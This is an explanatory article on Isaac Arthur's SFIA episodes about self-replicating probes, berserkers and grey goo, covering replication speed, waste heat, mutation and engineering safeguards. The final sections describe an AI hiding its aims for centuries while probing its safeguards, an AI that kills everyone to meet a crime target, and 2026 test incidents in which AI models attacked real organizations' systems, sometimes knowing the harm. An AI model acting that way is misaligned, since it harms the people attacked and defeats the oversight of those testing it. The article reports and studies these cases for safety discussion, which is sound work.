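# Isaac Arthur on self-replicating probes, berserkers and runaway machines

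## What are self-replicating probes and berserkers, and where does Isaac Arthur discuss them?

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself from materials around it. A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating spacecraft that travels to another star, builds copies of itself there and sends them onward. It is named after John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the 1940s. A berserker is a self-replicating probe that destroys life or civilizations. Nobody has built a von Neumann probe, but people have long argued about whether anyone could safely release such machines and why astronomers see no sign that anyone has.

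Isaac Arthur, an American science communicator with a degree in physics, has discussed both arguments repeatedly on Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), the YouTube series he writes and narrates. The series began in 2014 and now has more than 800 long-form episodes on subjects such as megastructures, interstellar travel, artificial intelligence and alien civilizations. He aims to keep even exotic topics within known science and plausible engineering. Arthur marked 250,000 subscribers in May 2018 with *SFIA 250,000 Subscriber Special*, and the channel now has more than a million.

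### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. He looked to biology for a way to get them, because organisms reproduce and some lineages grow more complex over time. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, describes the abstract plan he had reached by 1948. He started from Alan Turing's universal computer of the 1930s, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation if the tape holds the right instructions. Von Neumann's version could also assemble objects from the same kinds of parts it was made of.

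The plan has four components:

- a constructor (A), which reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine;
- a copier (B), which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller (C), which runs the other two in the right order;
- a stored description on a tape, where φ(X) stands for the tape that describes machine X.

To make the combined machine A + B + C reproduce, an engineer loads it with the tape φ(A + B + C). The controller passes the tape to the constructor, which follows it and builds a second A + B + C. This offspring has no tape yet, so it cannot reproduce. The controller then passes the tape to the copier, which duplicates it. Finally, the controller places the duplicate in the offspring and releases the offspring. In symbols, A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) has produced another A + B + C + φ(A + B + C).

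Using the tape twice avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build everything from instructions, including the tape, the tape would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only the machinery, and the copier duplicates the tape by copying its marks without interpreting them. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a sequence to copy letter by letter for their daughter cells. Taylor and Dorin compare the arrangement to a Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

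Changes to the tape are also inherited. If a few marks change, the constructor builds an altered offspring, and the copier passes the alteration to every later generation. Von Neumann set aside growing crystals as a trivial case of reproduction and required his machines to be capable of inheritable mutation as well as of making another like themselves. Adding the description of an extra device D to the tape gives offspring that can do everything the parent did and also what D does, so a machine can produce something more complex than itself. The builder of an interstellar probe would usually want a design that never varies, though, and Arthur thinks engineers could come very close to that.

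Von Neumann had worked out only one version of a self-replicating machine in detail when he died in 1957. It was a pattern on a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. A single machine with its tape needed about 200,000 squares, and the first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. The design leaves out fuel, energy and repair, so almost any outside damage would stop it. A real probe would have to provide for all three on journeys lasting decades or millennia.

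### From automaton to interstellar probe

*Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), on the long-running interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, points out that von Neumann did not apply his theory to space travel. Novelists made the connection early. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", an automated factory fires off pellets full of microscopic machinery that start building a replica of the factory, and one character wonders whether some pellets could reach escape velocity and spread factories through the universe.

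In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that an advanced civilization might send physical probes to nearby stars instead of beaming signals at them. A Bracewell probe would wait in a planetary system, listen for radio transmissions and repeat them back to the senders to announce itself. Because it would not reproduce, the builders would have to pay for one probe per star. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed avoiding this expense by giving the probe a von Neumann machine as its payload. The builders would need to launch only enough probes for one to copy itself in another system, and the probes would then spread through the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, 2026). Each generation would draw its materials from the system where it arrived. Tipler estimated that the process would fill the galaxy in about 300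 million years. He took the absence of such probes to mean that no one else is out there, as Michael Hart had concluded in 1975 from the absence of alien visitors.

Tipler also saw that a probe with a constructor on board could build anything its makers had stored a description of. His example was a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across, placed in orbit around an inhabited planet to get the inhabitants' attention. This flexibility also makes the probe dangerous, because it could build weapons.

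How soon self-replicating probes could be built is open to dispute. In a 2022 paper, *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, the engineer Alex Ellery argued that self-replicating machines are feasible with methods now under development. His group had 3D-printed electric motors that might eventually be made from materials available in every star system, and had identified a way to print neural network circuitry from similar materials. Motors and circuits are two of the harder parts of a replicator to make, but printing them in a laboratory is much easier than mining and refining the materials and assembling a whole replicator unattended around another star.

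Princeton physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a probe that was more like an animal. His "Astrochicken" was a spacecraft of about a kilogram, part organism and part electronics, that would hatch after launch, grow its own solar collector and feed on material from the moons and rings of the planets it visited. Dyson meant it for exploring the solar system. Centauri Dreams has described an interstellar version, a bioengineered craft that would navigate by pulsars and report home by laser. At a habitable planet, it would use local resources to grow a nursery and raise the first human colonists from frozen eggs and sperm. Both craft would grow and feed instead of relying on a factory, and a craft that can grow its own organs is partway to growing a second craft. Arthur included the Astrochicken in the title of an episode on von Neumann probes and covered Dyson's life and work in another, *A Tribute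 to Freeman Dyson*.

### Grey goo, berserkers and hegemonizing swarms

Writers on runaway replicators often conflate dangers that have different causes. Grey goo is a hypothetical mass of tiny replicators that consumes a planet's surface to make more of itself. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to University of Toronto Magazine, his replicators were nanometre-sized machines that ran on sunlight, drifted on the wind, fed on naturally occurring chemicals and ate every living thing on Earth. They needed no intelligence to do this. Arthur stresses the same point in a 2018 SFIA episode, describing grey goo as a vast swarm of dumb machines that behave like a typical microbe, eating whatever they can to make more of themselves. He considers it a real but manageable risk.

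Berserkers are machines programmed to kill. The American writer Fred Saberhagen introduced them in "Fortress Ship", a story in the January 1963 issue of the magazine *If*, and took the name from the Norse warriors who fought in a frenzy. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* describes them as enormous warships controlled by artificial intelligence and accompanied by smaller robots, left over from a long-past interstellar war and able to erase life from entire worlds. Theodore Sturgeon had written about a similar relic in 1948. Later novelists varied the machines' methods and motives. In Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987), they deceive humanity before destroying the Earth. The Inhibitors in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space* (2000) follow a very long-term plan that may ultimately be benevolent.

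Saberhagen's machines came out of a war, but a berserker need not have a hostile maker. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes how a civilization could send out harmless scouts whose programming picks up errors over aeons, until some scouts begin to produce destructive offspring that also reproduce. This origin depends entirely on mutation, an error in a replicator's design or instructions that passes to its copies. A berserker designed to kill needs no mutation, and a mutation might disarm it.

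A hegemonizing swarm consists of replicators that try to turn all available matter into copies of themselves or into one chosen product. The phrase comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Arthur's definition, in *Hegemonizing Swarms*, covers both a "living weapon" and a self-replicating machine. He pairs the episode with an earlier one on the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that makes paperclips until it has used up everything else. Unlike grey goo, such a machine can be brilliant, and it need not have any interest in killing anyone. A 2026 paper by the astronomer David Kipping, discussed on Centauri Dreams, describes a similar scenario in which probes convert planets into computing hardware with no more regard for the inhabitants than a property developer has for the small animals on a building site.

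The outcome may be the same for the people on the planet in all these cases, but the cases differ in other ways. A hegemonizing swarm would dismantle a barren moon as readily as an inhabited world, whereas a berserker would find nothing there to kill, though it might mine the moon for parts. Radio silence might protect a civilization from a berserker that hunts by listening for transmissions, but not from a swarm that consumes planets for raw material. A swarm that had consumed many star systems should also have left changes that astronomers could see, while berserkers might leave a galaxy that looks untouched.

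### Arthur's episodes on replicators

That last difference matters because much of Arthur's work on replicators belongs to his series on the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who discussed aliens with colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos, as Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* recounts.

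Arthur brings up grey goo early in the series, in *Fermi Paradox Apocalypse How* (4 May 2015). He surveys catastrophes that might end civilizations before anyone else could detect them, including biological warfare, artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and grey goo. He presents the replicator as one of several ways a species could destroy itself on its home planet.

Arthur devoted an episode to self-replicating machines on 15 September 2016. *Self Replicating Machines* introduces universal assemblers (machines that can build almost anything, including themselves), von Neumann probes, grey goo and berserkers. It touches on uses on Earth, such as medical nanotechnology, but concentrates on exploring and colonizing space, so it presents the dangers of replicators alongside the reasons for wanting them.

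Arthur's collaboration with Joe Scott, who runs the YouTube channel Answers with Joe, dates from 9 August 2018. In the first part, Scott describes five threats: artificial intelligence, global warming, asteroids and comets, gamma-ray bursts and the death of the Sun. Arthur discusses responses to them in the second part, *5 Ways The World Could End*. He covers grey goo together with artificial intelligence, the first of the five. Later in the episode, he describes moving a dangerous star by surrounding it with mirrors that reflect its light in one direction, which would slowly push it through space. He says self-replicating machines would be ideal for building so many mirrors.

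*Hegemonizing Swarms*, released on 8 July 2023, is about machines that try to convert all available matter. *Astrochickens & Von Neumann Probes*, released on 22 July 2023, is about exploration. In it, Arthur says that visiting the galaxy's trillions of worlds will take probes that are far more sophisticated than any existing craft and can build themselves. Another episode, *Grey Goo*, is about trillions of tiny runaway machines that might obliterate entire planets.

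*The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI*, released on 10 April 2025, is about machines that outlast their creators. Arthur calls these machines "Zombie AI", whether they replicate or merely keep running. He considers whether they could be hidden around the galaxy, watching, waiting or shaping the fate of younger civilizations. *Berserker Aliens*, which appeared around January 2026, discusses probes that hunt advanced life as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, and its subtitle calls them the deadliest answer.

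## How fast could runaway replicators spread?

In a 2018 episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, made with Joe Scott, Arthur says that grey goo would take "years not hours" to cover a planet. Replicators multiply by doubling, so a single machine could in theory become trillions within hours, and simpler machines would copy themselves faster. But copying gives off heat, and machines that worked too fast would melt, so they would have to spread more slowly. Arthur also compares grey goo to microbes, which vastly outnumber everything else alive and kill many people but have not overrun the Earth.

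He adds that such small machines would be very vulnerable. Shielding one against an electromagnetic pulse would add mass and make copying much slower, and any further defence or added intelligence would slow it more. He worries more about artificial intelligence than grey goo because AI is smart.

### Doubling and waste heat

Arthur does not show the calculation behind "years not hours", but a simple example (not his) shows why heat matters. Suppose a replicator with a mass of 10^-15 kg copies itself every 1,000 seconds, about as fast as the quickest bacteria divide. To reach 10^15 kg, roughly a fifth of the mass of all life on Earth, the population must grow by a factor of 10^30. That takes about 100 doublings, since 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30:

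100 × 1,000 seconds = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

In a similar illustration from 1986, Eric Drexler described replicators that outweigh the Earth in less than two days. As the podcast Skeptoid points out, his example assumes that they never run short of raw materials or fuel.

It also ignores heat. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, took from Drexler an estimate that building carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. In the example, the last doubling adds 5 × 10^14 kg in 1,000 seconds, so the waste heat is:

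5 × 10^14 kg × 10^8 J/kg ÷ 1,000 s = 5 × 10^19 watts

This is nearly 300 times the power the Earth receives from the Sun. A planet can shed heat only by radiating it into space, so the surface would have to reach about 1,150 K, or nearly 900°C, to radiate this much. Wood and paper can ignite at about 500 K, so the heat would burn the goo's food before the goo could consume it all.

Replicators that keep to a maximum temperature can make new copies only at a fixed rate once they reach it, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas considers machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds and keep the Earth's average surface temperature at or below 300 K (27°C). They reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the world's biomass, which would take a few hours if they were already spread around the globe. The remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

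### How much time would heat buy?

Freitas called the destruction of the biosphere by replicators "global ecophagy". He assumed diamond-like machines that feed on living things, because biomass supplies both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. He put the world's biomass at 5 × 10^15 kg. The table shows how long he calculated the last doubling would take at different surface temperatures and amounts of waste heat. The whole heat-limited stage lasts about twice as long.

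| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | about 20 months | about 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | about 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's starting temperature, without any replicators, is 281 K, so the first row represents a warming of about 4°C. He gives 20 months for complete ecophagy at that level of warming. That matches the time for the last doubling alone, and by his own rule the whole process would take more than three years. However, he counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass, although only about 23% of it could become replicators. Counting the energy for only the finished machines would shorten his times several-fold.

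These figures support Arthur's claim that grey goo could not consume the biosphere in hours, at least if its chemistry is wasteful. They do not support a timescale of "years" if the only limit on its speed is that nothing melts. At the boiling point of water, the planet would be dead but diamond or sapphire machines would be far from melting, and by Freitas's figures they could finish in a little over three weeks. The process would take years only if the goo barely warmed the planet, and nothing would keep a mindless replicator to that pace.

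The cryptographer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, made a similar objection a few weeks after the study appeared. He wrote that the 20-month scenario assumes the goo is trying to avoid detection, but people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature was. Finney also questioned the assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix, so Freitas was assuming that nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month estimate falls to about three weeks.

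Freitas argued that early replicators would probably be wasteful, especially if they had to digest many kinds of living material. He knew of no design that could approach the 0.1 megajoules per kilogram that Drexler thought possible in theory. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum heat output that depends on a replicator's growth rate, internal entropy and durability. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes the usual reading of this result as a universal link between heat and the rates at which replicators multiply and decay. Physics therefore sets no simple speed limit, and how much time heat would provide depends on how efficient the machines' chemistry is.

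### Grey dust and other ways around the limit

Heat limits replicators that run on sunlight much less, since most of that energy would have warmed the planet anyway. Freitas considered a "grey dust" of airborne machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air. Such machines would be very difficult to design, but if they were already well spread out, they could block all sunlight in about two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would give only about three and a half hours' warning, although sensitive dust monitors might detect the machines much earlier.

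This scenario also allows a rough check on Arthur's argument about shielding. Freitas's smallest replicator has a radius of about 59 nanometres, and sunlight would quickly damage it. Adding enough graphite to protect it from ultraviolet light increases its radius to 275 nanometres and its mass a hundredfold. By Freitas's formula, the copying time rises from about 10 minutes to 46 minutes. Arthur is right that shielding slows replication, but in this scenario the shielded machines still darken the sky in two days.

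The distance replicators must travel can also slow their spread. Machines drifting on the wind would need about a month to reach the whole planet from one release site, but about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. An accident in one laboratory would therefore spread much more slowly than a planned attack from many sites.

Freitas also described replicators that could grow large populations before they touched the living world:

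- "Grey plankton" would feed on methane and carbon dioxide in the sea, where there is far more carbon than in all living things, and then move onto land.
- "Grey lichens" would build themselves from rock using solar power, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere.
- Malicious replicators could multiply quietly, then stop copying and spend all their effort on destruction.

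Goo that multiplied slowly enough to avoid obvious warming would need many years, and regrowing plants might replace some of what it ate. Finding it would require direct sampling of soil, air and seabed. Freitas thought defenders could detect all these threats in time, but only if they had prepared. For grey dust, he imagined machines with tiny nets, launched from a million sites, that could sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. About 10^21 microscopic monitors would inspect every plant and animal cell once a year for hidden replicators.

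Finney replied that such a system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could destroy the world many times over before anyone built it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book on replicators, takes the middle position that defences should be feasible but will need significant effort to develop and deploy. Arthur's comparison with microbes is weak here because living things have evolved defences against bacteria over billions of years, whereas people would have to invent defences against grey goo. Fast-growing bacteria can also digest only certain foods in certain conditions, while the goo in these scenarios eats almost anything.

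### Building a probe from an asteroid

Biomass is convenient food for a replicator because organisms have already collected the carbon and stored the energy. A von Neumann probe would arrive among rock, metal and ice, and would have to mine and refine materials and manufacture parts before it could make a copy.

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects a probe to take a few years at most to copy itself, roughly 100,000 times longer than the 1,000 seconds in the grey goo example. Peter Marinko (2026), who has spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, doubts that the copying cycle would work at all. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published on Centauri Dreams, he agrees that the laws of physics allow such probes but objects that nobody has worked out every step from raw rock to finished machine.

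The probe would first need ore. Ellery proposes asteroids that are about half iron, nickel and cobalt alloy and half silicate minerals, with carbon-rich asteroids supplying water, carbon and salts. An ordinary drill would push itself off an asteroid because gravity is too weak to hold it down, so he suggests copying the wood wasp's egg-laying organ, which has two halves that take turns gripping and digging. Marinko considers separating useful minerals from waste harder than digging, because the methods used on Earth rely on gravity, water or air. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work, but nobody has demonstrated either on an industrial scale in microgravity, and both handle fine, clinging dust badly. Readers of Centauri Dreams pointed out that a factory could spin to create artificial gravity.

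The next step is refining. Ellery would use carbon monoxide to turn the metals into compounds that are easy to separate, at 55°C for nickel and 175°C for iron, and then recover the pure metal. For metal oxides, he would pass a current through the powdered oxide in molten calcium chloride at 900–1,000°C. Marinko worries about the furnace, because its heat-resistant lining has to be made at high temperature in another furnace, which a probe starting from nothing wouldn't have.

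Some readers suggested using magnetic fields to melt metal in mid-air. In his follow-up, *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) accepted that this could work for nickel-iron, though it would lose a lot of heat. Extracting metal from oxides would still require a hot, closed container. Ellery's carbon monoxide process avoids the furnace for metal that is already in metallic form, but his molten salt bath needs a vessel that can withstand it.

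The probe must then turn the refined materials into working parts. Ellery treats every robot as a set of electric motors controlled by a computer, so a probe that can make motors and electronics can make the rest. His group's 3D-printed motor still had wound coils and needed some assembly by hand. For the electronics, he proposes vacuum tubes, which need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. His group had not printed any when the paper appeared.

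Vacuum tubes would avoid the need for a semiconductor factory, which depends on tens of thousands of specialized inputs and which Marinko sees as perhaps the whole problem. But the tubes are bulky, and Ellery himself says an interstellar probe must be highly intelligent. He hopes to save space by wiring them as analogue neural networks. Marinko also points out that almost all electrical insulation on Earth comes from petrochemicals. Ellery has a stronger answer to this, which is that a probe could make silicone from silicon and simple gases.

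### The parts a probe cannot make

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a system can make. Marinko says that a 1980 NASA study assumed closure of about 90–96%, with the remaining parts coming from home. These parts, called "vitamins", are the hardest to make and include computer chips, precision bearings and sensors.

A replicator that can make almost all of its own parts, but not every one, could not run away for long. If a 100-tonne factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. A stock of 40 tonnes is then enough for ten copies, however quickly the factory works. When a reader suggested that a factory growing by 1% a day would double in 70 days, Marinko replied that the doubling time was not the problem. A factory that must import 1% of its parts stops when the imports run out.

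Partial replication can still be useful. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small probe that would carry its microchips from home and copy about 70% of its mass. They expect it to be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) warns that a growing space industry that can't make all its own parts would eventually need enormous quantities of them launched from Earth. It proposes sending simple machines first and having each generation build more advanced ones until the industry can supply itself.

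*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar factory that would recycle its chemicals, run on nuclear fission and use asteroid material to supply the missing ingredients. For full closure, the factory must have every ingredient and also turn them into parts good enough to build the next factory. Marinko has begun a paper design called Project Hephaistos that will list every part a probe cannot make for itself and the mass of each one.

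Several of Marinko's readers pointed out that life is the strongest evidence that complete self-replication is possible. He replied that life manages it by tolerating errors, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years. A probe has to build a particular machine to precise specifications within decades. He argued that if engineers relaxed those requirements enough to copy life's methods, they would be seeding a biosphere and could no longer predict what it would become.

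## Can replicators be kept from mutating or changing their goals?

Arthur thinks engineers could make mutation so rare in replicators that it would be unlikely to happen even once in the history of the universe. He says so in the 2018 episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur that he made with Joe Scott. He argues that living things mutate because evolution rarely favours safeguards against mutation, and that humans exist only because their ancestors mutated. Machine designers have no such reason to tolerate errors.

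Arthur overstates the biology, because cells do have safeguards against mutation. Their enzymes proofread new DNA and repair mismatches, leaving roughly one error per billion letters copied. Natural selection favours this accuracy because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, but only until greater accuracy would do the organism more harm than good. Engineers can make a replicator copy its instructions more accurately than cells copy DNA.

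### How machines can copy without errors

Arthur doesn't list any methods in the episode, but computer engineers have good ones. The simplest is to store several copies of the data. Suppose a probe's blueprint contains 10^12 bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between inspections. A single copy would pick up about a million errors. With three copies, the probe can compare them bit by bit and keep the majority value, which is wrong only if the same bit has flipped in at least two of them. That leaves about three errors. With five copies, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 100,000.

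A checksum catches what this voting misses. It is a short number calculated from the whole blueprint so that almost any change to the blueprint changes the number. Before building anything, the probe recalculates the checksum and compares it with the stored value. If they differ, it discards the blueprint and makes another copy. A damaged blueprint can still pass if it happens to give the right number. If a fleet makes N copies, and each has a chance p of containing an error that the check misses, the expected number of faulty copies is Np.

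An ideal 256-bit checksum has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Suppose there are 10^11 probes, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, and random damage affects every blueprint before the check:

Np = 10^11 × 2^-256 ≈ 10^-66

When the expected number is this small, it is also the probability of getting even one faulty probe. For the 10^30 microscopic machines in the earlier grey goo example, the result is about 10^-47. These calculations are not Arthur's, but they support his claim for random copying errors. However, a shorter 32-bit checksum, common in computer networks, would let through about 23 faulty probes in the same worst case.

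Another approach is to make copying errors fatal. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the Foresight Guidelines, safety rules that nanotechnology researchers drew up in 1999 and 2000, which recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint. One changed bit in an ordinary blueprint might produce a machine that differs in a single part and still works, which gives evolution something to act on. In a suitably encrypted blueprint, the same change would scramble all the instructions, and the machine could build nothing. Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption to stop viruses from hijacking their genes.

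### What the calculation leaves out

The 10^-66 figure assumes that the checker works. If one probe in a billion had a checker that approved everything, a fleet of 10^11 would include about 100 such probes. A broken checker would not alter the blueprint, and offspring built from a sound blueprint would have working checkers. But if a parent passed on a damaged blueprint with a newly calculated checksum, all its descendants would accept the damaged version as correct. Designers could prevent this with a digital signature, a kind of checksum that any probe can verify but only the makers at home can issue. Even so, the odds of a mutation would depend much more on the hardware's reliability than on the checksum's length.

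Exact copying would also reproduce any flaw or harmful purpose in the original design in all 10^11 probes. Sabotage differs from random error because a saboteur looks for a change that will pass the check. A probe that could redesign itself to suit an unfamiliar asteroid would have to approve the new blueprint without an original to compare it to.

Goal drift, a gradual change in what a machine pursues, can happen even if the machine's blueprint stays the same. A machine that learns changes its memory and behaviour as it runs, so two probes built from identical blueprints might pursue different goals a thousand years later. In SFIA's *AI Run Government* (2021), Arthur mentions the worry that people might misprogram an AI or let it mutate over time.

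He also shows how a goal can cause disaster without changing. He imagines an AI told to minimize crime in a district that has a million people and about 1,000 crimes a year. The AI kills everyone, because a million murders spread over 1,001 years come to slightly fewer than 1,000 a year, which it counts as a long-term drop in crime. Checking copies for errors would not catch this, because the AI is following its original instructions.

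### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that faults in a probe's hardware could build up over generations even if its software never changed. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited precision. A slightly inaccurate probe would make slightly worse tools for its offspring, and those offspring would make worse tools still.

Kowald, who works on ageing at Newcastle University, took the idea from research on ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein, so they help make the next generation of ribosomes. If their accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation works less well than the last until protein production collapses. Biologists call this an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

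In his model, a probe's working condition after n generations is S(n), and the time it needs to make a copy is T(n):

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the share of function that each generation keeps, S_d is the level at which replication fails, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumed that each generation loses 5% of its function (q = 0.95) and that replication stops at 10% (S_d = 0.1). He set k at 425, so that the first copy takes 500 years. The stars in the model are 5 light-years apart, and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light.

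The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and 114,000 to cover the next 100. By the 44th generation, making one copy takes about 90,000 years according to the formula. The 45th generation cannot replicate, so the probes never get beyond 225 light-years. Without deterioration, they would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

The breakdown follows from the model's assumptions, since any value of q below 1 eventually stops the probes. Kowald calls it a toy model and accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid an error catastrophe, but he argues that they would have no reason to. Quality control takes time and extra equipment, so the design that replicates fastest would copy itself slightly inaccurately. Even perfect probes would need about 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light-years away, and Kowald guesses that their makers would live for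 a few thousand years at most.

This is plausible for some builders but may not hold for all of them, because a society of machines might plan much further ahead. A factory also need not pass on its own wear, since the blueprint still gives the correct dimensions and a probe could measure its parts against a fixed standard such as a wavelength of light. Human toolmakers have repeatedly built machines more precise than the ones they started with. Ageing on the journey may be harder to overcome. Marinko asks whether any material could survive 10,000 years or more in transit, and suspects that ageing limits probes as much as missing parts do.

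Deterioration mostly supports Arthur's case on safety, since a probe that wears out stops copying itself. But it would be dangerous if a safeguard wore out before the replication machinery did.

### Safeguards that do not need perfect copies

Some designs would remain safe even with copying errors. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a "broadcast architecture", in which the builders carry no plans and a central computer sends them each instruction as they need it. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, carries a full description of itself on its tape. The book compares the builders to ribosomes, which follow chemical messages from the cell's nucleus. In one experiment it cites, blocking one type of message cut production of the matching protein by 98%.

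A builder that loses its signal stops in the same way. But anyone who seized the transmitter would control every builder, and a probe ten light-years from home would wait 20 years for a reply.

Designers could also make replicators depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature. Marinko treats dependence on imported "vitamins" as an obstacle to self-sufficient probes, but the Foresight Guidelines recommend it as a safeguard. A mutant would need a whole new process for making the missing ingredient, which would take more than one changed instruction.

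Copy limits and termination dates are easier to add, but also easier to lose. One probe becomes more than 10^11 after 37 doublings, so designers could set a limit of 37 generations. However, a single fault in the counter might free one line of descendants from the limit, and natural selection would favour that fault because those probes would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped.

It may be safest never to release replicators. A closed factory could replicate its own machinery and send out only products that cannot reproduce, such as medical devices. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that highly productive nanotechnology does not require free-roaming replicators, and that governments should ban anything resembling a dangerous one.

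Arthur comes closest to this approach in a 2020 episode about societies that have turned against AI. He says that if 3D printers could produce weapons of mass destruction in someone's basement, people would probably restrict the printers to guarded industrial sites and secure both the hardware and the design files. He is predicting how a society would react to dangerous printers, not setting out rules for replicators. He doesn't mention broadcast instructions, artificial ingredients or copy limits in that episode or the one with Joe Scott.

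These safeguards suit factories much better than interstellar probes. The Foresight Guidelines say that replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, but a von Neumann probe is useful only if it can. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned against building such probes. Anyone who still wanted to build one would have to rely mainly on exact copying.

The guidelines were also voluntary. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill requesting a study of possible safety standards for self-replicating machines, among other things. The final law asked only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

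### Testing an intelligent machine in a simulated world

Arthur considers AI more dangerous than grey goo because an intelligent machine could look for ways around its safeguards. He thinks of an AI as another person, perhaps one based on a copy of a human mind. He does not expect it to make itself smarter at an ever-increasing rate, because people have long tried, with mixed success, to produce smarter people.

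In the Joe Scott episode, Arthur proposes switching an AI on inside a simulated world to see whether it becomes homicidal. He thinks the possibility of such a test might also restrain an AI in the real world, because an AI clever enough to plan a genocide would also be clever enough to suspect that it was in a simulation and that someone smarter was watching. Arthur imagines a new AI reading Wikipedia and learning that humans outnumber it seven billion to one, have committed genocide before and were able to build an AI. It might not believe that humans were weak, even if it had accurate information showing that they were.

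Arthur then raises an objection to his own proposal. A patient AI could behave well for decades or even centuries and make itself indispensable, while using innocent-looking projects to find and test the safeguards around it. Generations would live and die believing it was their friend. He concludes that simulated testing is not a perfect safeguard.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases. This is some evidence against careless or impulsive sabotage, but an AI waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same result.

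A different problem appeared in 2026, when AI models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

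Arthur expected an AI to be more careful if it doubted that its world was real. These models had been told that nothing around them was real, and they acted recklessly. A simulation meant to reveal dangerous behaviour can therefore encourage it if the simulation is not fully sealed.

But a mistaken belief about being in a simulation does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorized action by AI agents against real people and organizations.

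AISI later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make its attacks less frequent, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

Both organizations had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show how often released models would act this way. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they do not look like the work of Arthur's patient AI. But AISI's replay suggests that an AI can recognize that an action is harmful and still take it.

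### Many minds or one?

Arthur's other safeguard is variety. In the SFIA episode on AI government, released on 1 April 2021, he rejects the idea of copying one excellent mind thousands of times. A police officer who seemed ideal might have used bribe money to improve his reputation, and copying him would give the government a million corrupt officers. Arthur would instead start with the hundred best candidates.

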